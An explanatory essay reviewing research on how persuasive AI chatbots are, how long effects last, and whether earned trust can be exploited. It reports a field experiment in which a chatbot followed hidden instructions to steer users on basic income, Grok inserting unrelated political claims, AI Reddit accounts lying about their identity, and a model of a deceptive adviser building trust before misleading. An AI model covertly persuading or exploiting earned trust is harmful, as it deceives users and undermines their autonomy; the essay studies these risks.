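People clearly resisted wrong advice more than right advice, partly because they already knew some of the answers. But Claude's advantage over the human persuaders was larger when misleading people. The gap between the two rows is 43 percentage points for Claude and 50 for the humans, so people were somewhat worse at telling good advice from bad when it came from the AI. Claude's influence declined over repeated questions, while the human persuaders' did not. This supports Stafford's prediction that people will trust unreliable models less, at least when the models are wrong often enough to notice.

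Vigilance therefore seems to work only partly in these conversations. People respond to reasons and become warier of a source that keeps misleading them, but they can't tell during the conversation which of the claims behind those reasons are true. A person in a slow conversation makes only a few such claims, whereas an AI can make dozens, so the accuracy of what people come to believe depends much more on whoever builds and instructs the AI.

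### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured opinions minutes after the conversation. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that this is too narrow because persuasion also involves behaviour and longer-term changes in belief. Such a narrow measure can also hide why people resist. They read transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiments and found that some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, including one who told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". Resistance was especially important among people most invested in their theory, and the researchers worry that arguing with such people could strengthen their beliefs.

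Studies that followed people for longer differ widely in how much of the effect lasted. The 2024 reduction in conspiracy beliefs was still there after two months. In the 2025 experiments on political issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their listeners five to ten months after the contest with human persuaders, and 2,782 rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

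The AI's remaining effect is small, but politeness towards the researchers is unlikely to explain it, since few people would remember months later which answer had seemed expected. The effect is also slightly larger than the immediate effect of advertisements on candidate ratings, which Coppock and colleagues found to be about 1% of the length of their scale. The two studies covered different subjects, so the comparison is rough.

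Changing people's opinions may not change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied actions such as signing petitions and donating money. They found that an AI's effect on attitudes could be unrelated to its effect on behaviour, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act.

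The fourth experiment in the contest with human persuaders therefore measured donations. Each listener received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity. The researchers told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve. Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, compared with the control group.

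These donations were real, but the most anyone could lose was the £1 the researchers had just given them. Someone might give away 50 pence to end a pleasant conversation on good terms and still refuse a monthly payment from their own bank account. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 to divide, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

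A persuader who wanted a lasting effect would probably have to talk to people again. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations would maintain the change or people would tire of them.

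## Whether persuasive AI conversations happen outside experiments

In these experiments, researchers paid people to talk to the AI, usually about a subject the researchers had chosen. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a chatbot, ask it about something else or close the window.

The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that persuasion takes two steps: people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Across a whole population, this means roughly that

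average effect = share who receive the message × effect on those who receive it.

A paid experiment ensures that people receive the message, so it measures only the message's effect on those who do. If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only one person in 100 has it, average opinion moves by 0.1 points. Vigilance mostly concerns how people respond to a message they have received, so a persuader can fail to reach people without anyone having resisted it.

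### What it costs to get a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate both steps. They began with two survey experiments on acceptance, with 10,417 participants. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to one group that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, while another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher supporting the same policy. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved attitudes by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. In the second experiment, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than campaign ads lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

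Chen and colleagues then added the cost of reaching people. If a campaign spends $6 to get one voter into a conversation, and 12 in every 100 such voters change their minds, it pays $50 per persuaded voter. Using real-world figures, they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. They still doubted that chatbots posed a substantial threat at the time, because campaigns can expand their traditional methods much more easily than they can get many people to talk to a chatbot.

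Chen, Kalla and Le found in 2026 that newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. That should make each conversation more valuable to a campaign, but it doesn't make voters more willing to talk to an AI.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

A company that owns a popular chatbot has already solved much of this problem, because its users come to it every day. Velez and colleagues tested what such a company could achieve by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice conversations, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. About 4,400 enrolled. To get them used to the chatbot, the researchers paid them for four weeks to use it for tasks such as planning trips and looking up economic data. Participants who already had a favourite chatbot could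 transfer their preferences in a document.

The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In the stealth group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income. The control group used the same chatbot without these instructions. The third group also used the chatbot without these instructions, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

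Under its hidden instructions, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences about basic income when a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation. It was to leave the subject alone if no natural opening came up. A second AI checked these additions and removed some that seemed forced.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because it comes up in everyday conversations about work and money. They expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60% of the stealth group, but in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

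The stealth group's attitudes shifted by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD after the single overt conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the stealth effect ran from zero to 0.069, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate. Weekly surveys showed no detectable effect at any point and no sign of one building over time.

Models that were poor persuaders would have produced the same result, so the researchers tested the two models behind their chatbot separately. In direct conversations about basic income, the models moved people by 0.56 and 0.82 SD. During the four introductory weeks, the researchers gave the chatbot a similar hidden instruction to speak well of social media and paid participants to discuss that subject. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore work when people are certain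 to discuss the subject of the hidden instruction.

### Rarity explains only part of the gap

The 0.034 SD is an average over everyone in the stealth group, including people who never received the message. Assignment to this group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is less than 60% because it excludes mentions of basic income that didn't argue that side and any arguments for that side that people would have heard without the hidden instructions.

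If the instructions affected only the people who heard these arguments, then 51 people in every 100 account for the whole effect and the other 49 contribute nothing. So

0.51 × effect on those exposed = 0.034,

and the effect on those exposed is 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 SD.

That is still only a fifth of 0.36. If rarity alone explained the gap, the people who heard the arguments would have moved as far as those in the overt conversation. The stealth group's average would then have been 0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 SD, more than five times the actual result.

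The stealth message was also much shorter. In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical overt one. A 54-word aside, like Mercier's subway advertisement, has no room for a long argument. If persuasion rose in proportion to word count, we would expect an effect of 0.36 × 54 / 212 ≈ 0.09 SD, which is close to what the researchers found. This calculation is crude, but it fits the evidence that AI persuades people by giving them a lot of information.

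There was no sign that repetition made up for the brevity of the conversations. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many chances the chatbot would get to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted chances went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. This test was weak, because if every conversation had the same small effect, the first group would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the second, too little for the experiment to detect.

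Fading probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, whereas people in the stealth group might have heard their last argument weeks earlier. Effects were larger among people whose conversations had recently given the chatbot an opening:

| Stealth group | Average effect | Effect on those exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.034 SD | 0.07 SD |
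| Opening in the last seven days | 0.059 SD | 0.09 SD |
| Opening in the last 24 hours | 0.099 SD | 0.14 SD |

People who had just been discussing money or work may differ from the rest in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the effect fades. But it suggests that the tenfold difference between stealth and overt persuasion would have been smaller a month later. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect of the overt conversation had faded at that rate, it would have dropped to about 0.14 SD. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, which could have settled this, but they cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

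### Users noticed

The stealth chatbot changed people's opinions of itself more than their opinions of basic income. Compared with the control group, the stealth group rated the chatbot 0.13 SD higher on "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 SD higher on seeming biased. The difference on "trying to persuade" is 0.13 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to about one person in eight giving a rating one point higher. The stealth group was also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend or to keep using it.

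This is evidence of vigilance, since nobody told participants which subject to watch. But unlike ordinary users, they knew that they were in a study and might come across persuasive information. Noticing also had limited consequences, since the stealth group trusted the chatbot about as much as the control group did and sent it about as many messages, though the weekly payments gave them a reason to continue.

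Velez and colleagues argue that a company could persuade people more effectively by raising politics more often or arguing harder, but that users would then be more likely to notice and leave. People who had the overt conversation rated it 1.55 SD higher on how much it tried to persuade them than a control group rated a chat about autumn. The researchers also generated overt replies to 437 messages that had led to stealth arguments, and a model trained to predict which answers people like scored the stealth reply higher 67% of the time.

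In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. This clumsy steering was easy to notice, even for users who knew nothing about South Africa, because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. But the public hears only about attempts at steering that somebody notices, so this case can't show how often subtler ones succeed.

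Outsiders may be able to catch some covert persuasion, because it has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could send a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers change. This would work best against a company that pushed all its users in the same direction. A chatbot that argued differently with different people, as theirs did, could look balanced to an auditor who compared only its average answers.

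### How often people raise politics themselves

Users who ask a chatbot about politics give it an opportunity to persuade them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. In about 25 conversations (0.01%), someone asked whom or what to vote for.

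Other figures from before the election are similar. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used Anthropic's data from April and May and defined politics more narrowly. It found that about half a percent of American conversations were political, the same share as for home furnishing. Nearly half of these political conversations produced an explanation, and 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. On the platform built by Velez and colleagues, 0.74% of conversations were about the midterms.

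These percentages make political conversations sound rarer than they are for any one person, because people have many conversations. Someone who has ten a week will have 80 in eight weeks. If each has a 0.51% chance of being about an election, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9949⁸⁰ ≈ 34%.

The true share of users is probably lower, because some people talk about elections often and others never do. The same calculation for voting recommendations gives less than 1%.

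Political use of AI also rises sharply around elections. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. Velez and colleagues relied on the September figures when they called such conversations rare. People who get advice on the day they vote would also not be protected by the fading of its effect, even though losing most of an effect within months makes AI persuasion seem less worrying.

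Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged, whose views are hardest to change. That may be true of people who want to argue about the president, but Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help weighing their options or choosing in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Mia Taylor's ballot had dozens of local contests. Even an engaged voter may know nothing about most of the candidates in contests like these, which leaves little to check a chatbot's answer against.

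Most of these conversations involve no attempt to persuade anyone, but they show that many voters would receive a persuasive message if the company behind a chatbot decided to send one or if the chatbot had an unintended bias.

### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns don't own a popular chatbot, so they have to start conversations with voters themselves, and in 2026 some used AI to do this by text. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots because they could make more voters feel heard. These systems work from material the campaign has approved and can hold thousands of conversations a day.

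Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Only about 1% of them, just over 10,000 people, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

Companies that sell these services report more interest. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), Marty Santalucia of the texting firm Vector Political says 5% to 10% of people respond, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But Santalucia also says the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. Both statements could be true if the firm texted each person several times.

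Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign covered by CBS News in which 1.7% of the voters contacted replied, and between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. That is two or three of every 1,000 people contacted, though an hour is far longer than the conversations in most experiments.

Zaller's two steps show what a 1% response rate does to a persuasive conversation. Suppose the Wisconsin assistant raised support for its candidate by 10 percentage points among the people who replied. Across everyone it texted, the effect would be

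0.01 × 10 = 0.1 percentage points.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck estimated that the advertisements they tested in 2016 moved voting intentions by 0.7 points among people who watched them. Such an advertisement would only have to reach one in seven of the same voters to match the chatbot's effect. The people who reply to the chatbot may also already like the candidate, which would leave even fewer people for it to persuade.

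Refusing to reply can be a form of vigilance. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who was getting up to five political texts a day, told NPR that even if an AI offered her good information, "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that". She couldn't judge the sender's motives, so she distrusted the message, as Mercier would expect. But many people presumably ignore such texts because they are busy or annoyed, and their silence doesn't show how they would judge the arguments.

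### Three sceptical readings

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness "the 'easy' part". Simon expects the difficulty of getting people's attention and changing settled views to limit good uses of AI as well as bad ones. For example, a health agency with a chatbot that could talk people out of smoking would still have to get smokers to talk to it.

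Tadepalli thinks experiments put persuasion on "easy mode" because participants sign up, give the AI their attention and treat it as a trusted source, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. Velez and colleagues' field experiment tests the last point. They drew all three groups from the same pool of volunteers, and one overt conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of stealth persuasion. Having unusually open-minded volunteers therefore can't explain the difference, though it could make both effects larger than they would be among people who never sign up for studies.

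Tadepalli also infers from the midterm results that AI persuasion had little effect. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. If the advertisements had changed minds, Tadepalli argues, Republicans should have gained late in the campaign and outperformed their polls. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

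This inference is weak because the result combines the effect of AI with everything else that happened. Write A for the number of points the advertisements gained for Republicans, and E for everything that helped Democrats beat their polls, including mistakes by the pollsters. The polls then underestimated Democrats by

E − A = 4.

E is 4 if A is zero, and 5 if the advertisements gained Republicans a full point. The election result is the same in both cases, and nobody has an independent measure of E that is accurate to within a point. The result makes an enormous effect less plausible, but it doesn't show whether the technology is useless or could decide a close race. Any voters the advertisements persuaded before the last polls would also have shown up in those polls, so they wouldn't have caused a surprise.

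An advertisement made with AI also doesn't converse with voters, so its failure is weak evidence about whether conversations persuade. A campaign could isolate the effect of a chatbot by having it text voters in randomly chosen precincts and comparing the votes there with those in the other precincts, as Coppock, Green and Porter did with advertisements.

Tadepalli's evidence from foreign influence operations is somewhat better, because it measures reach directly. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But these are only the operations that OpenAI caught, and a successful one might have been better hidden.

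Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, but thinks experiments may understate what AI can do because they usually test older models and ethical rules forbid some effective methods. In Linch's example, researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The AI accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, people had rated the quality of the model's arguments at only about the 78th percentile. The Reddit accounts also lied about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor.

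The researchers didn't pay these Reddit users to have a persuasive conversation, so AI persuasion can work outside the laboratory. But the forum's users were already willing to listen, much like paid participants in an experiment. The case supports Simon's view that attention is the main obstacle, and it suggests that AI can persuade people well in places where they go looking for an argument.

### How far the field experiment can be generalised

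Velez and colleagues tested one issue, universal basic income, on which they expected opinions to be easy to change. Politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, so party loyalty gives voters little guidance. The researchers expect even smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election. They also paid people to keep using the chatbot and added features that steered conversations towards the economy, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would normally have had.

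Other features of the design may have made the measured effect too small. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be brief and to give up if no opening appeared. They changed only these instructions, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had trained models to be more persuasive in 2025. A company could also have its chatbot draw on biased sources, which the experiment didn't test. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks before the persuasion began, whereas some people have used the same one for years.

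A company could instead push its users gently to the left or right on every subject, which would give it far more chances to persuade them than promoting a single policy would. Velez and colleagues reply that this would also give auditors more answers to examine. Nobody has yet tested this approach in an experiment.

Their estimates also don't rule out an effect large enough to matter. On the imagined ballot, stealth persuasion gained one percentage point, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, which would exceed the winning margin in many elections.

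The opportunities are growing too. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* put election-related activity at just over 1% of all use of its products in the weeks before that year's presidential election. The 2026 figure of more than 5% isn't directly comparable, because it covers only the Claude app on a single day. But midterms usually attract less interest than presidential elections, and Anthropic says more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier American election.

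## Whether trust earned by reliable advice can be exploited

Unlike the participants in the field experiment, someone who has used the same chatbot for years may have acted on hundreds of its answers and found nearly all of them right. Vigilance is supposed to produce this kind of trust, which a source earns by being right or useful. But people check a source less when they trust it more, so an adviser's good record makes them more likely to miss its rare errors.

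### When checking isn't worth the trouble

Suppose an adviser is wrong 0.5% of the time, acting on a wrong answer costs the user $1,000, and checking an answer costs $10 in time and effort. On average, a check saves

0.005 × $1,000 = $5,

which is half of what it costs, so a sensible user won't bother. Checking would pay only if the adviser were wrong more than 1% of the time.

Oddly, this means that a worse adviser can leave its user with fewer false beliefs. Over 1,000 answers, and assuming that a check always catches an error, two advisers would compare like this:

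| Adviser's error rate | What the user does | Cost of checks | Cost of errors | False answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Checks everything | $10,000 | $0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | Checks nothing | $0 | $5,000 | 5 |

The user with the better adviser is still $5,000 better off, so it makes sense to stop checking and put up with the five errors.

People seem to check less when checking is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify.

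The calculation assumes that errors fall at random. Suppose instead that all five errors are among the ten questions the user asks about pensions. The adviser is still right 99.5% of the time overall, but wrong about pensions half the time. Checking one of those ten answers saves $500 on average and still costs $10. The user has no way of knowing this, because the overall record is the same in both cases. Random spot checks don't help much either, because they catch these errors no more often than other rare ones.

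Concentrated errors are also worse for a population. Random errors mislead users in different directions, so they partly cancel out, but errors that all favour one candidate in an election add up.

### Sobel's model of credibility

Anyone who wants to mislead people on a chosen topic can benefit from building a good record first. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a listener who has to decide whether to trust a speaker who may share the listener's interests or oppose them. The speaker can demonstrate reliability only through actions, so even an opponent has a reason to provide accurate and valuable information until exploiting the resulting reputation becomes more beneficial.

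A simplified example shows when a speaker gains by exploiting earned trust. Suppose the speaker loses whatever the listener gains, the listener learns after each answer whether it was true, and a single lie ends the relationship. The speaker answers 100 questions honestly, each worth $1 to the listener, and then lies about one worth $500. Honesty costs the speaker $100 and the lie earns $500. If the last question had also been worth only $1, the speaker would have given up $100 to gain $1, and would have done better to lie at the start. The danger comes from the uneven stakes, so the listener can reduce it by not relying on a record of honest answers to small questions for a large decision.

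The model also shows how little an honest record may reveal about motives. Suppose the listener starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the speaker is an opponent. If an opponent would lie half the time on questions like these, five honest answers reduce that chance to

(0.5 × 0.5⁵) / (0.5 × 0.5⁵ + 0.5) ≈ 3%.

But if an opponent would answer all such questions honestly to gain trust, the chance stays at 50% after five honest answers or 5,000. A good record always shows competence, but it shows benevolence only if an opponent would have behaved differently.

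Intelligence services have long used this strategy. According to the CIA's *Observations on Double Agent*, Soviet services were willing to give up valuable information through an important double agent so that the other side would trust him. Some fraudsters build trust in much the same way.

### How well the model fits an AI adviser

The speaker in the model has goals and plans ahead. An AI system may do neither, but its owner can do both. The owner's interests usually overlap with those of its users, who pay for good answers, and conflict only on certain subjects, such as the owner's products or laws that would restrict its business. These conflicts are enough to produce the dangerous pattern, in which the adviser is reliable on nearly every subject but unreliable where the owner has something to gain.

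Sobel's assumption that motives are uncertain fits AI well, since few users know what instructions a company has given its chatbot. The company can also change those instructions overnight and still keep users' trust.

In the simplified version, the listener always discovers the lie. Chatbot users often won't discover a lie, so the chatbot could mislead them repeatedly without losing any of their trust.

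The assumption that reliability shows only in actions fits chatbots least well. Auditors can ask a chatbot the one question it might answer falsely a thousand times in advance, which nobody could have done with a double agent. They learn little from this, though, if the owner changes the chatbot's instructions afterwards.

The same problem can arise without anyone intending harm. A medical system might be accurate about most patients but wrong about a group that was rare in its training data, and doctors who had learned to trust it on other patients would have little reason to check. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect. An accidental bias is at least present from the beginning,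 when users are still checking, whereas a deceiver can wait until they have stopped.

### Automation bias

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and hospitals long before chatbots existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of this work by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. They distinguished complacency, a tendency to rely on an automated system, from automation bias, a tendency to adopt its advice without verifying it. They explained both by how people divide their attention. Someone who has to monitor a machine that hardly ever fails while doing other work will sensibly turn their attention to the other work.

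*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that closely resembles Sobel's model. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To establish the system's credibility, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

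These are large effects on trained people doing their own job, but the study can't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to them, because every radiologist saw those suggestions. The drop also overstates how often wrong suggestions turned right answers into wrong ones, because the higher figures include help from correct suggestions.

Other medical studies report much less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%. Correct advice led them to correct an error in only 29. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong AI answer led doctors into error in 12 cases, or 0.2%. However, these percentages are shares of all cases, including those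 where the AI was right. An AI that is wrong in one case in 500 can't cause harm in more than 0.2% of cases, even if doctors accept every error.

A better measure is how often people stick to a correct answer when the AI contradicts it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. But this depended heavily on the sources:

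| Physician's view of the AI's sources | Adopted the AI's correct answer | Resisted the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None supported its answer | 34% | 92% |
| At least one supported its answer | 76.9% | 34.8% |

The physicians were using a good cue, since the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question thought a source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. They were misled mainly in the uncommon cases where the cue was wrong, as we would expect from the checking example. But the figures for resistance come from only 48 decisions, and physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the sources.

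### Whether a good record makes people easier to mislead

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied the adviser's track record, which none of these medical studies did. Participants answered questions about physics, probability and logic, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer.

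In the third of four experiments, the AI argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or in none of them. In the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer, on a question that the participant had got right and felt sure about. Half of the participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. Among those who had full conversations with the AI, the share who switched to the wrong answer at the end was:

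| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not | 38% | 48% |

People who received feedback clearly took the AI's record into account. Without feedback, there was no strong evidence that an AI that had always been wrong was less persuasive than one that had always been right, because the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

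The left-hand column is the most relevant to exploitation. Both groups received the same good advice, but those who saw it confirmed were much more likely to give up a correct belief afterwards. The AI seems to have earned their trust. But they also learned from the feedback that they had been confidently wrong about two of the four earlier questions, so they may also have trusted themselves less.

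Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI "starts high and is lost rather than gained". In the first conversation of their fourth experiment, before the AI had any record, it persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it. After four right answers the figure was 90%, and after two right and two wrong it was 55%. Human advisers began at 50%, and a good record hardly raised that figure. If this holds outside the laboratory, a deceptive AI could win people's trust without a long period of honesty, as long as it avoided errors that they found out about.

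People also failed to learn from errors they had noticed for themselves. In the third experiment, participants who received no feedback accepted the AI's false answers much less often than its true ones during the first four conversations. But rejecting several false answers didn't make them warier of the AI in the fifth conversation. They seem to have judged each answer without drawing any conclusion about the AI itself.

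### Evidence that people ignore the record

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found the same thing with moral advice. In the study, 490 British participants tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which gave some of them sensible advice and others nonsense. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the chatbot recommended daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the sensible version at 38 and the absurd one at −33.

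AdviceAI then gave a well-written recommendation on an everyday dilemma, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the $200 agreed or to a stranger for $300. Participants' opinions moved by an average of 18.5 points out of 100, even when the chatbot had produced nonsense a few minutes earlier. In another experiment, giving good reasons for a recommendation made it no more persuasive than giving none, but absurd reasons seemed to make it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer one response at a time, and do so whenever the advice "seems good enough".

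If people always ignored an adviser's record in this way, nobody could exploit trust earned by good advice, but Stafford's hope that people will stop trusting unreliable models would also fail. Moral dilemmas may be a special case, since nobody can confirm that the advice was right. People may also have had little reason to think that a chatbot's odd ideas about office plants were relevant to a recommendation that made sense on its own.

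The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues is a weaker test outside the laboratory. Average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the four introductory weeks. Stealth persuasion then had an effect of 0.060 SD on people who trusted the chatbot and 0.021 SD on those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

That result leaves open whether trust makes a difference. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.09 SD around the difference of 0.039, so the true difference could be zero or more than three times the experiment's average effect. The researchers also didn't assign trust at random, and people who trust a chatbot may be easier to persuade for other reasons.

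### Familiarity without feedback

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied how reliance changes from day to day. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the chatbot had no information about them, one had a memory of their earlier conversations, and one had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in.

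Participants rated all three versions as more competent and more useful each day, and became more willing to take their advice. Personalisation did not speed up the rise in perceived competence. At first, participants were less willing to take advice from the two personalised versions, though the one based on the questionnaire partly caught up. The version with a memory had nothing stored on the first day, so its different instructions must have caused its poor start.

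Participants had little chance to find out within five days whether advice about a strained friendship had worked. Their growing confidence therefore seems to have come more from familiarity than from a record of success, and familiarity is not evidence of competence. However, the increase was small, and the analysis excluded the roughly 10% of participants who dropped out, some of whom may have found the chatbot useless.

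In a final task, participants could accept the chatbot's ideas for unusual uses of a household object, and some of the ideas were impossible. Those who had used a personalised version accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the others. Every group had already talked with the chatbot for five days, so the study can't show whether familiarity itself made people less careful.

### How quickly trust recovers

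A deceiver who could quickly regain trust after being caught would have less to lose by lying. The checking example gives a rough idea of how quickly that might happen. Suppose the user estimates the adviser's error rate from its record and checks its answers whenever the estimate is above 1%. If the first known error comes on the 50th answer, the estimate is 2% and the user starts checking. After 50 more correct answers, the estimate falls to 1% and the user stops checking. If the first error comes on the 500th answer, the estimate is only 0.2%, so the error doesn't lead the user to start checking.

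Excusing an adviser's error because its other answers were correct is reasonable if its errors are random. But if the error was a sign of bias on one subject, correct answers about recipes are no evidence that the next answer on that subject will be right.

There is little direct evidence on how fast people's trust recovers. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites research on human relationships suggesting that a well-handled error can even deepen trust. The experiments by Jones and colleagues can't show recovery because they never had an unreliable AI become reliable. The ratings that Landes and colleagues collected suggest that recovery can be fast. The absurd version of AdviceAI rose from −33 to about 1 after a single sensible recommendation, although it remained 30 points below the version that had always been sensible.

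### Reputation, rivals and limited trust

A company with a popular chatbot has a strong commercial reason not to exploit its users' trust. Suppose that trust is worth $20 billion in future business and there is a 5% chance the public would discover a deception and leave. The expected loss is $1 billion, so deceiving users pays only if it brings in more than that. This should rule out most petty deceptions. The field experiment gives this argument some support, because even mild stealth persuasion made users slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it.

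Reputation protects people less well when the stakes are high, which is also when Sobel's model predicts betrayal. It doesn't deter a hacker or a disloyal employee, who won't bear the loss of reputation, and it can't prevent a bias that nobody intended. A company might also pass off a deception as a mistake. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants knew that one version of the AI had been wrong four times, but thought it was about as likely to have been mistaken as to have been told to mislead them.

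Rival chatbots can make checking advice much cheaper. If asking a second chatbot cuts the cost of a check from $10 to $1, and the second chatbot catches every error the first one makes, each check prevents $5 of losses on average and is worth doing every time. Users then don't have to guess which topic the errors are concentrated in. Even if the second chatbot repeated 60% of the first one's errors, a check would still prevent $2 of losses on average, more than its $1 cost.

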